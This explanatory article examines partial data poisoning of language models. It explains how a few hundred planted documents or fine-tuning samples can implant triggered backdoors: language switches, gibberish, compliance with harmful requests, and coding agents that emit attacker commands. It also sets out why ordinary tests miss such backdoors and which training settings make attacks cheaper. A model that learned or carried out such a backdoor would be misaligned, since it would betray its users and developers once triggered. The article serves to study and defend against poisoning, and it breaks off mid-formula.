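# Partial data poisoning: planting backdoors in language models through a small share of their training data

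## How language models are trained and what a backdoor is

Partial data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through a small part of its training data. The attacker can write or alter some training samples but cannot change the training code, the settings or the finished model. The usual aim is to plant a backdoor, which makes the model show a chosen behaviour (the payload) only when the input contains a chosen feature (the trigger). Language models are vulnerable to this attack because their developers train them on text that other people wrote, and there is too much of it for anyone to read. Who writes this text, and how much checking it gets, varies from one stage of training to the next.

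A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model takes in and produces text. A document is one piece of training text, such as a web page or a file of source code. The weights are the numbers inside the model that turn input into output. A large model has billions of them, and training adjusts them. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the training text, so lower is better. A batch is the amount of text over which the training program averages the loss before each adjustment to the weights.

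### Pretraining

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model, and at every position the model gives a probability to each possible next token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the quantity that training maximises as

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

where θ stands for the weights and x_t for the token that really came next. The loss is this sum with its sign reversed. Nothing in it refers to who wrote the text or why, so a paragraph that a vandal posted last week counts for as much as a paragraph from an encyclopaedia. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, generally needs further training before it suits any practical use.

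Most developers don't publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes all of it, so its Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion weights) show what each training stage contains. The pretraining text has 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). About 76% of the tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so anyone who can put up a web page can contribute to most of this text. Another 14% come from academic PDFs and 7% from code on GitHub. The 7-billion-weight model goes through the whole mix once, in batches of about 4 million tokens, so training adjusts its weights roughly 1.5 million times.

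Software reviews nearly all the training data. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents and used rules to remove pages that were on a blocklist, too short or too long, full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases, or not in English. That left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each remaining document for quality, so that the mixing program could discard the worst and repeat the best up to seven times. Human annotators helped with the PDFs by identifying which kinds of document held private information. But a person looking at one document per second, without sleeping, would need more than 120 years to get through the final mix.

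Quality classifiers seem to respond to a document's form. The developers of Gaperon, a family of open French-English models, hid 35 exam-style questions from standard AI tests among some 100,000 web documents and scored them all with four quality classifiers. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the classifier used for the previous Olmo generation put every question from two of the three test sets in its top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make such a question about twenty times more likely to appear in a training batch. The experiment tested leaked exam questions rather than poisoned documents, but it suggests that developers shouldn't treat a quality score as a judgement of a document's origin or purpose.

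Between pretraining and the later stages, the Olmo team added a shorter training run on 100 billion tokens of selected material. According to their labels, more than half of this material is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote or rewrote it. One component consists of Reddit threads that GPT-4o mini turned into multiple-choice questions. A stranger's post can therefore enter the training data in a reworded form that a search for the original wording would not find.

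### The later stages

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer teaches a base model to answer by training it further on prompts paired with good answers, with the same kind of loss as before. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model this took about 2.27 million examples. At a minute an example, one person would need about nineteen years of full-time work to read them all. Most of the prompts came from collections that outsiders had published, including logs of real conversations with chatbots. Other companies' models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. The checks were again automatic. Programs ran generated code against test cases and confirmed that answers met the stated constraints, and filters removed unfinished reasoning, excessive repetition and answers in which the model named a different developer. Staff also asked the candidate models what Ettinger and colleagues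 call "vibe-test" questions, to check the models rather than the data.

Commercial developers also pay people to write examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data and that an attacker could become one of them. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than the feasibility of poisoning the web.

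Preference tuning comes next. In the classic version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model produces several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The developer then optimises the language model against the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* describes this arrangement, with human reviewers who judge responses on quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. For its reasoning models, the Olmo team took 200,000 prompts, had a strong model write the preferred answer to each and a far weaker model write the rejected one, and trained directly on the pairs, without human rankings. The team filtered the preferred answers but not the rejected ones, reasoning that a wrong answer still makes a useful contrast. Machine-generated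 preferences are cheap to produce in bulk, but they can carry over the biases of the model that did the judging.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Olmo 3's reasoning models used 104,869 prompts for this, most of them from published collections of mathematics, coding and instruction-following problems. Software compared mathematical answers with a reference solution and ran code against test cases. Open-ended chat has no such check, so another language model gave each response a score between 0 and 1. An outsider who contributes to this stage supplies only the problems and the material used to score attempts, not example responses for the model to imitate.

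These later stages use far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training, meaning all training after the base model, at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. Another open model used 37.5 billion tokens for post-training and 8 trillion for pretraining. The same few poisoned samples therefore make up a much larger fraction of a fine-tuning set than of a pretraining corpus, though whether that fraction determines an attack's success is a separate question.

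Olmo 3 represents the strongest commercial models fairly well in its mix of data suppliers, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It lists Common Crawl, the company's own web crawler, private third-party datasets, conversations of ChatGPT users who have not opted out, synthetic data, and material commissioned from vendors and experienced professionals. The screening it mentions is all aimed at illegal content and uses automated filters, keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files. Anthropic describes a similar mixture for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Neither account is detailed enough for an outsider to trace a single document. The EU's AI Act requires such summaries, but AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from Trinity College Dublin, found that the 80 it collected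 were vague and incomplete and that summaries for another 46 models were missing.

### A harmless backdoor

The Gaperon team openly planted a backdoor in its own models so that other researchers could study it. The trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. When it appears in English text, the model continues in French. A second Latin sequence makes it switch to German.

A clean sample in the training data is a web page written in English throughout. A poisoned sample starts in English and switches to French after the Latin trigger words. The two look alike until the trigger, and the text after it is still readable prose, with no malicious code or abuse for a filter to catch. The team scattered 25,600 poisoned samples per language, each appearing once, through a corpus of trillions of tokens. It then tested the triggers on 1,000 newer web documents. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights,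 switched language about 90% of the time, and the models with 8 and 24 billion weights switched 98% to 99% of the time. The team tested only one quantity of poisoned samples, so these results do not show how few would have been enough.

Nobody had to alter the training method to get this effect. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write training on poisoned data as a single minimisation over two groups of samples:

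$$\min_{\theta} \left( \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i), \tilde{y}_i) \right)$$

Here L is the ordinary loss, f_θ the model, x_i a sample and y_i the output it should produce; the tilde marks the attacker's versions. Training looks for one set of weights that makes the total small. When a poisoned sample first appears in training, the model gives French almost no probability after an English sentence, so the loss there is high and causes a large change to the weights. A change that made French more likely after all English text would raise the loss on billions of clean documents, and later batches would reverse it. A change that makes French more likely only after those three words lowers the second sum and barely changes the first, because clean text hardly ever contains them. The total is therefore lowest for a model with both behaviours,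 and repeated adjustment moves the weights towards it.

The link may also be easy to learn because the model can already do most of what the payload requires. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, in the Gaperon models. They copied the heads' internal signals from a run with the real trigger into a run with a lookalike, and measured how much likelier the foreign continuation became. Of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten that mattered most when the model chose its output language in the normal way. Chance would produce almost no overlap. So training mainly had to connect a new cue to the mechanisms the model already used to write French.

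This evidence has gaps. Removing the shared heads badly disrupted the German switch but did little to the French one in the two larger models, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large amount of French in the training data. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), they also could not get a readable signal for the German trigger in the 8-billion-weight model, and they suspect that the model knows too little German. A change of language is also a mild payload, and they say it is still unknown whether a harmful one borrows existing parts in the same way.

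### Why ordinary tests miss it

Developers judge a model by giving it questions and scoring the answers. The Olmo team tested its base models on 43 tasks covering mathematics, code, science and reading. A backdoored model does as well on such tests as a clean one, by design. Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's accuracy on clean test data is nearly equal to a clean model's and the trigger reliably works. A test can expose the backdoor only if it contains the trigger, so adding more questions of the usual kind does not help. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are 125 trillion three-word sequences, and a tester has no reason to try one before another.

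Trying phrases similar to the trigger isn't much help in finding a backdoor either. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, then tested it with phrases that resembled the trigger without matching it. The model continued in English, as it did on text with no trigger. This precision helps the attacker because it keeps users from setting off the backdoor by accident and gives testers no partial signal that they are close to the trigger.

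Researchers first described backdoors in image classifiers, where the trigger is a pattern added to a picture and the payload is a wrong label. Guo and colleagues date the earliest demonstrations to 2017, the year of BadNets. Experimenters have since planted backdoors in language models through pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and preference data, with payloads that range from gibberish to compliance with requests the model would otherwise refuse. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, find that triggers now include long text templates, themes and cues that cross from one language to another. They suggest treating a trigger as a conditional pattern rather than a single string, which makes triggers even harder to find by guessing. Their survey also covers backdoors in agents, which are language models that call tools and run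 commands. An agent's payload can be an action on somebody's computer, which may be complete before anyone reads the output.

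## What the attacker controls and what she does not

Guo and colleagues distinguish two levels of control that a backdoor attacker can have over a model's training. Under full control, the attacker trains the model herself, for instance because a company outsourced training to an untrustworthy firm, and she can change every part of the process. Under partial control, an honest party trains the model, and the attacker can interfere only with the collection of the data and, in some cases, its labelling. Partial data poisoning is a backdoor attack under partial control.

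### The definition

Guo and colleagues write the training set as the union of a benign part and a poisoned part. The poisoning rate α is the poisoned part's share of the whole:

$$\mathcal{D}^{\alpha} = \mathcal{D}^{b} \cup \mathcal{D}^{p}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|\mathcal{D}^{p}|}{|\mathcal{D}^{p}| + |\mathcal{D}^{b}|}$$

With 9,900 benign samples and 100 poisoned ones, α is 1%. The trainer doesn't know which samples are poisoned and minimises the ordinary loss over all of them, which gives the two-part sum in the previous section. Dividing that sum by the number of samples leaves its minimum in the same place and shows how much weight the attacker's part carries:

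$$\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_\theta \Big[ (1-\alpha)\,\bar{L}_b(\theta) + \alpha\,\bar{L}_p(\theta) \Big]$$

Here $\bar{L}_b$ and $\bar{L}_p$ are the average losses on benign and poisoned samples. The attacker controls only two parts of the expression. She writes the poisoned samples, so she decides which behaviour makes $\bar{L}_p$ small, and she can raise α by getting more of them into the training data.

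Some papers print a formula that would give the attacker more influence than she has. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) and *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both add the average loss on clean data to the average loss on poisoned data with equal weight. With 100,000 clean samples and 100 poisoned ones, each poisoned sample would count 1,000 times as much as a clean one. A trainer who can't tell the two apart can't weight them this way. The formula is presumably loose notation, but anyone who takes it literally will overestimate the attacker's influence.

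The attacker can influence training only through her examples. She can't choose the loss, so she can't add a term that makes the backdoor harder to find or quicker to learn. She also can't choose the training settings or the order of the samples, and both affect the result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack worked best when the poisoned samples were spread evenly through training. When they all came at the end, 100 or more samples still worked if the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, stayed constant. When the learning rate fell steadily during the run, poison at the end had little effect because the last changes were tiny. Shuffling the data prevents the attacker from controlling the order, but it also spreads the poisoned samples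 evenly, which is the arrangement that worked best for the attack.

The value of α depends on whether one counts tokens or documents. Pretraining sums the loss over tokens, so a long document weighs more than a short one. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained command-line agents on poisoned web text. In one run with the largest model, 2,500 poisoned documents of about 200 tokens each made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens. Documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix average about 1,500 tokens. In a corpus with documents of that length, the same poison's share of documents would be seven or eight times larger than its share of tokens.

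A low overall poisoning rate can also hide a high rate within one part of the data. For classifiers, Guo and colleagues define a class poisoning ratio β, the poisoned share of the samples that carry one particular label. If a dataset has ten classes of 990 benign images each and an attacker adds 100 poisoned images, all with the same label, α is 1%, but β for that label is about 9%. In their fine-tuning data, Souly and colleagues always included equal numbers of harmful requests with a refusal and harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. Adding up to 100,000 ordinary instructions made α very small, but half of the harmful requests were still poisoned.

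### What different studies let her do

Studies of partial data poisoning share this definition but differ in what else they allow the attacker, so their success rates are often not comparable.

The attacker's basic power is to add a limited number of samples at a particular stage of training. Hu and colleagues let her insert any text into the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of the tokens. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes her a third-party provider who contributes a small fraction of a fine-tuning set. Both limits count only samples that reach the training data. The Olmo team kept fewer than 4% of the web documents it started with, so an attacker who needs a given number of poisoned documents in a corpus may have to publish many more.

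An attacker can know the training recipe without controlling it. Guo and colleagues let a partial-control attacker know the model's architecture, loss and settings, but not change them. The attacker in Hu and colleagues knows none of these, nor the tokenizer, the rest of the data or the format in which the finished agent will receive its instructions. *A Comprehensive Overview of Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) merges knowledge and control into one scale. Its white-box attacker knows and can modify both the data and the model, while its black-box attacker can alter some of the data and knows nothing about the model. This scale leaves out someone who attacks an open project like Olmo 3, since she could read the data and the recipe but would control only her own samples. For closed models, attacks that work without such knowledge are better evidence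 of risk.

Control of the labels matters more. In a corrupted-label attack the attacker assigns the labels herself, for instance by adding a trigger to a picture of a stop sign and labelling it as a speed-limit sign. In a clean-label attack the trainer assigns the labels, so the attacker can only add the trigger to pictures that already belong to the class she wants the model to predict. Corrupted labels teach the trigger more strongly, because nothing else in the picture explains the label. In a clean-label sample the picture itself explains the label, so the loss is already low and learning the trigger reduces it only a little. But anyone who looks at a mislabelled stop sign can see the error. Guo and colleagues therefore think corrupted labels are realistic under partial control only when the poisoned samples are so few that nobody notices them.

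In pretraining, each token is the label for the text before it, so the author of a web page writes the labels along with the inputs, and the clean-label restriction hardly applies to her. In supervised fine-tuning, the label is the answer. An attacker who submits prompts with answers controls the labels, but one whose chatbot prompts end up in a published log may not, which puts her in the position of a clean-label attacker. For Olmo 3, for example, other companies' models generated most of the answers. In preference data, the label is the ranking.

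Studies also differ on whether the attacker can supply the trigger after deployment. Hu and colleagues compare two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other is a file path containing a certain company's name, which the company's own machines supply. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the model's inputs at all. Their trigger is the emotional tone of a request, which an angry user could supply by accident. An attacker who relies on a file path or emotional tone needs no access to the deployed system, but she can't choose when the payload appears.

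### Measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and it can vary a great deal depending on how researchers count. Guo and colleagues leave out test inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, because a clean model would give the attacker's chosen answer on those anyway. Tong and colleagues keep such inputs. They poisoned a judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, so that it would give a competitor the lowest score. The judge already gave that score 61% to 81% of the time before the attack, so the 96% rate afterwards overstates the attack's effect. To account for this, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, also report how much the rate rose from that of the model they started with.

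Studies of agents differ on whether the payload has to run. Hu and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the output contains the attacker's command. They had another model check a sample, and it classified 94% to 98% of these commands as ones that would have worked if pasted into a terminal. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, also requires the payload to execute and have its intended effect. Some payloads have no direct yes-or-no test. For a backdoor that produces gibberish, Souly and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, and counted a rise above 50 as a success.

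Guo and colleagues use "clean accuracy" to mean accuracy on the ordinary task, while Souly and colleagues use it to mean the share of trigger-free outputs that do not contain the payload. A model can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. Its clean accuracy was 100% by their definition, but its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%. The poison did not cause this drop, since the same fine-tuning without poison lowered the score to 50%. Part of the reason was that the models had become worse at answering with a single letter.

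Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs containing a lookalike of the trigger on which the model behaves normally. The same Llama model scored 93%, so about one lookalike in fourteen set off the backdoor. The measure is harder to apply when the trigger is a family of strings. Hu and colleagues' agents reacted to company paths absent from the poison about as often as to paths in it (92.0% and 92.2% after supervised fine-tuning). The attacker wants this breadth, so a tester has to decide which paths belong to the family before calling any path a lookalike.

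Hu and colleagues report most of their results as Pass@32. They run each prompt 32 times and count it as a success if the payload appears at least once. Their Pass@1 is the share of all single attempts that produce the payload. Suppose a tester has 1,000 triggered prompts and runs each one 32 times, which makes 32,000 attempts, and the payload appears in 576 of them. Pass@1 is 1.8%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of 1.8%, Pass@32 would be

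$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 0.44$$

The same model would then score 1.8% on one measure and 44% on the other.

The 1.8% was measured on the largest agent (4 billion weights) with the rare-string trigger, after all stages of training. Pass@32 was 10.5%, well short of the 44% expected if every prompt were equally likely to succeed. About 105 prompts in every 1,000 produced the payload, in five or six of their 32 attempts on average, and the rest never did. With the path trigger, 50.9% of single attempts succeeded (Pass@1) and Pass@32 was 92.7%, so the "roughly 92%" in the paper's abstract is a Pass@32 figure.

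The right measure depends on the victim. Hu and colleagues justify Pass@32 on the grounds that a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. For one person who makes one request once, the right measure is Pass@1. If 32 people each make a different request, clustering no longer lowers the chance that at least one of them falls victim. That chance is close to the 44% in the calculation, about four times the published 10.5%.

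The gap between the two triggers also calls for some caution, because the test requests were different. The rare string came with routine file and log tasks, from which the team had removed anything that asked for a download or an installation. The company paths came in requests to set up machines, where running a remote script is a fairly natural answer. The agents almost never emitted the payload in tests without a trigger, but those tests used ordinary shell tasks, so it remains unclear how the agents would treat a set-up request that doesn't mention the company.

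### Degrees of partial control

Partial control covers people in quite different positions.

| Position | Writes the input | Decides the target output | Chooses which samples to poison | Sees the other data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web author, page used for pretraining | Yes | Yes, the page's own words are the target | No, crawlers and filters decide what gets in | Rarely |
| Web author, page that someone else later scores or answers | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
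| Annotator | Often | Yes | Only among the items she handles | A small part |
| Supplier of one dataset among several | Yes | Yes | Yes, within her dataset | Only if the others are public |

Tong and colleagues grade access by whether the attacker can choose the inputs, the labels, and the subset of samples to poison. Minimal access, which represents web poisoning, gives her only the inputs. Partial access, which represents a malicious annotator, adds the labels. Full access adds the choice of subset. They tested each level on a judge based on Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on 100,000 graded answers, a tenth of which were poisoned. The attacker wanted top scores for her own model, which she had trained to put the trigger in all its answers. With a rare word as the trigger, the judge gave the top score to none of 80 answers before the attack. After the attack, it gave the top score to 1.25% with minimal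 access, 25% with partial access and 93.8% with full access.

Tong and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed more often when the attacker has more access, which is true of their averages but not of every case. When the trigger was a style of writing, the success rate was 85.0% with partial access and only 62.5% with full access. In that partial-access run, clean accuracy, measured as the judge's agreement with GPT-4o mini on clean answers, fell from 42.5% to 23.8%, so the attack was also easier to notice.

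Their labels for the levels can mislead too. Minimal access in this experiment means clean-label poisoning, in which the team put the trigger only into answers that already had the top score. A web author who poisons pretraining text does not face that limit. Their example of full access is a victim who downloads poisoned weights, which lies outside partial data poisoning, but they simulated an attacker who picked samples with lower scores and relabelled them. A supplier of a complete dataset could do that without touching the model.

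Most suppliers can't see what else goes into the training set. Li and colleagues studied this limit in image classifiers by restricting the attacker to a small number of pictures, to pictures from only some of the classes, or to pictures from a different source than the victim's. Existing attacks became much less successful as the restrictions tightened. They attribute this to the classifier learning to rely on the ordinary content of the poisoned pictures as well as on the trigger, which makes the trigger less effective when the content at deployment is different. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Hu and colleagues found that the path trigger still worked on test prompts whose topics did not overlap with those of the poison, but they had deliberately spread the poison over thousands of topics.

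### What partial data poisoning is not

Data poisoning does not always involve a trigger, and Souly and colleagues treat backdoors as a subclass of it. Untriggered poison changes the model's behaviour in general, for instance by making it favour a product whenever the product comes up, so ordinary questions about the product can reveal it. The distinction is less clear when the trigger is a topic. One backdoor that Wu and colleagues built makes a classifier label any text about AI as negative. That classifier could equally be called prejudiced against AI, and under either description a tester would find the fault by thinking to test that topic.

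Prompt injection happens after training, when an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. It works on a clean model and stops when the text is removed. Poisoning and prompt injection can combine, because an attacker may have to get a rare-string trigger into an agent's input in the same way as an injected instruction. But the trigger itself contains no instruction. Hu and colleagues gave their triggered prompts to agents trained without poison, and none produced the payload, so the behaviour came from the weights. Yang and colleagues also use "backdoor attack" for tampering with the worked examples in a prompt, which involves no training.

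A retrieval store is a collection of documents that a system searches while it answers. Planting a document there changes what the model reads but not its weights, so deleting the document ends the attack. Deleting a poisoned sample from a training set does not change a model that has already learned from it. A planted document can become a poisoned sample if the developer later trains on the store or on logs of conversations that quote the document.

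Dataset repositories can also hold programs, such as a script that unpacks the files. If a malicious script runs on the developer's machine, the attacker may be able to steal passwords or change the training code, so she is no longer limited to adding samples. This is an ordinary software attack delivered with the data, and reading the training text would not reveal it. Li and colleagues list code as a route to a backdoor separate from data poisoning, alongside outsourced training, ready-made models, collaborative training and changes made after deployment.

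### Hard cases

An attacker may supply the entire fine-tuning set. She then controls every sample, but α is the share she actually poisons, which may still be 1% or less. This is still partial data poisoning because the developer chooses the base model, the loss and the settings, but it is the strongest form. The attacker decides how much clean data to include, what it is about and, if the developer doesn't shuffle, the order of the samples. The developer can still inspect the samples but has no data from anyone else to compare them with.

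Developers are not supposed to train on benchmark questions, but some of these questions reach the training data anyway. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment that gave base models a few questions from a test and checked whether they continued with others from the same test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, together with the reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. If a benchmark's author has poisoned the questions and a developer trains on them, the author is in the same position as a web author, except that developers have a reason to want her data.

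A developer may have a model rewrite the questions before training, so that the attacker wrote only the source of the final sample. This is still partial data poisoning, since the poison reaches the model only through the data. Wu and colleagues also consider an attacker who controls both the training data and the test that scores the result. This attacker goes beyond partial data poisoning because she also influences how the developer judges the finished model. If the developer uses the benchmark only for scoring, there is no data poisoning, since no poisoned sample reaches training, but the benchmark can still do harm. According to Wu and colleagues, Roesner and Kohno (2026) used poisoned benchmarks to steer developers towards prompts and agent software that led an unchanged model to write vulnerable code.

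The last case is a contractor who supplies data and also picks the learning rate. This goes beyond partial data poisoning because she sets part of the training procedure, although she still can't change the loss or edit the weights. Control of the learning rate can greatly reduce the number of poisoned samples she needs. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 samples to answer in German when a trigger appeared. At the lowest learning rate they tried, the attack needed 90 poisoned samples to pass an 80% success rate, and at a rate sixteen times higher it needed 20. A safety margin based on the developer's usual settings would therefore not hold against this contractor, or against a supplier who recommended a high learning rate on the dataset's web page if the developer followed the advice.

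## Does the share of poison matter, or the number of samples?

Researchers who studied poisoned pretraining data used to measure an attacker's strength as the percentage of the training text she controlled. Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose gibberish backdoor Souly and colleagues later borrowed, let the attacker write 0.1% of the text. Measuring strength this way implies that if the corpus doubles, the attacker needs twice as much poison for the same effect.

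The assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data made large models look safer than small ones, because developers usually train bigger models on more text. The Chinchilla rule of thumb from 2022 recommends about 20 tokens per weight, or 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million weights. To poison 0.1% of those tokens, an attacker would need about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length of the poison that Souly and colleagues used. The attacker would need about 155,000 documents for a model with 13 billion weights, and about 3.5 million for Olmo 3, with its 5.93 trillion training tokens. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the newer experiments with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, calls the percentage method unrealistic because it involves amounts of poison that "would likely never exist in reality".

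Zhang and colleagues could not have tested the assumption, because they trained every size of model on the same number of tokens. Testing it requires increasing the size of the corpus while keeping the number of poisoned documents the same.

### The same poison in more clean text

Souly and colleagues ran that test in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each of the 24 resulting setups with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

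They chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it without first training the model to follow instructions. Each finished model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and they compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations.

With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training, against the 50 that they counted as a success. As a poisoning rate for the largest model, this is

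$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. If the attack's success had depended on the share of poison, an attacker who needed 250 documents against the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 against the largest.

The result is less exact than "near-constant" may suggest. Souly and colleagues tested only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so they know only that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250. It could differ between models by a factor of about two without their experiments detecting it. Comparing the models during training gives a finer check. Because the poison was spread evenly, every model had seen half of the poisoned documents by the halfway point, regardless of corpus size. With 500 documents, the backdoor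 appeared at about the same stage of training in all the models, while with 250 the timing varied more.

The model and corpus grew together in the main series, so dilution with clean text may weaken the attack while larger models make up for it by learning faster from few examples. The runs with half and double the usual text partly separate the two effects, because they changed the corpus fourfold while the model stayed the same. The attack worked equally well, but fourfold is a much narrower range than the whole series covers.

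### Why clean text dilutes the poison so little

A simplified calculation shows how the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share. Suppose that each training step averages the pull of b samples in a batch and moves the weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. If g_j is the pull of the poisoned sample j, then β poisoned samples together move the weights towards the payload by about

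$$\Delta\theta_{\text{poison}} \approx \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{j=1}^{\beta} g_j$$

The formula does not include the size of the corpus. Doubling the clean text halves the average amount of poison in each step but doubles the number of steps, so the total stays the same. Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the backdoor behaviour. The formula is only a rough guide, because real optimisers rescale each step and later clean training does weaken a backdoor somewhat.

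The formula predicts that a higher learning rate should lower the number of samples needed. Souly and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 samples at several learning rates. The GPT-3.5 Turbo runs described earlier also match the predicted direction, but the number of samples needed fell by less than the formula implies, by a factor of 4.5 for a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate.

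The formula is less accurate when poisoned samples are crowded into few batches. The researchers took a half-trained copy of Pythia, the open model with 6.9 billion weights, and resumed its pretraining with the English-to-German backdoor. Poisoned batches were 10%, 25% or 50% poison and came at every step, every second step or every fifth. For a given number of poisoned samples, how often the poisoned batches came made little difference. But the more poison each batch held, the more samples the attack needed in total. The researchers suspect the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. A batch produces only one update, so several hundred poisoned samples in one batch teach the model less than the same samples spread over many.

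This hardly affects a realistic attack. If 250 documents land at random among the 1.5 million batches of Olmo 3, two of them will almost never share a batch, so the number of poisoned updates equals the number of documents. Batch size could matter more, because the formula divides each poisoned sample's pull by b, and developers of large models use very large batches. These ablations varied the share of poison in a batch but not the batch size, so they don't show how well 250 documents would work in batches of several million tokens.

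In a related test on the same model, Souly and colleagues varied the overall poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% and plotted attack success against the number of poisoned samples seen. The runs fell on nearly the same curve. Each run lasted 300 steps of 1,024 samples, so at the lowest rate the model saw only about 300 poisoned samples, and the full fiftyfold range of rates can be compared only over the early part of the curve.

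They also tested whether more training on clean text makes a model harder to poison. They took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 pretraining batches and trained each on batches made entirely of poison, at the same learning rate. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, and the last copy was no more resistant than the first, despite four times as much clean training.

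Fine-tuning gave different results. When the poison came last, Llama needed more of it after 10,000 clean samples than after 1,000. Twenty poisoned samples at the start of a run left some of the backdoor in place at the end, while twenty at the end planted nothing. So the clean samples made the model harder to poison but didn't fully remove a backdoor it had already learned. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation. The fine-tuning and Pythia results may be compatible, because Pythia's four full batches contain about 4,000 poisoned samples, enough to hide a difference that matters when there are twenty. The claim that clean data hardly matters is based on experiments with poison mixed evenly through training, which is also what a developer gets by shuffling.

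### Fine-tuning and the fitted curve

In their main fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a harmful-compliance backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They shuffled the poison into sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, trained for a single pass and repeated each setting five times. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned samples, and making the dataset a hundred times larger had very little effect.

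GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved similarly. When the payload was answering in German, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples for all three dataset sizes. The harmful-compliance payload took more poisoned samples on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on Llama. The researchers could not find out why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method. The difference could come from the method, the learning rate or the size of the model. It shows that the number of poisoned samples needed in one training setup doesn't carry over to another.

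They then looked for a formula that links the attack success rate to the dataset size n and the number of poisoned samples β. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries out combinations of simple operations and keeps a short expression that fits the measurements. For Llama the result was

$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

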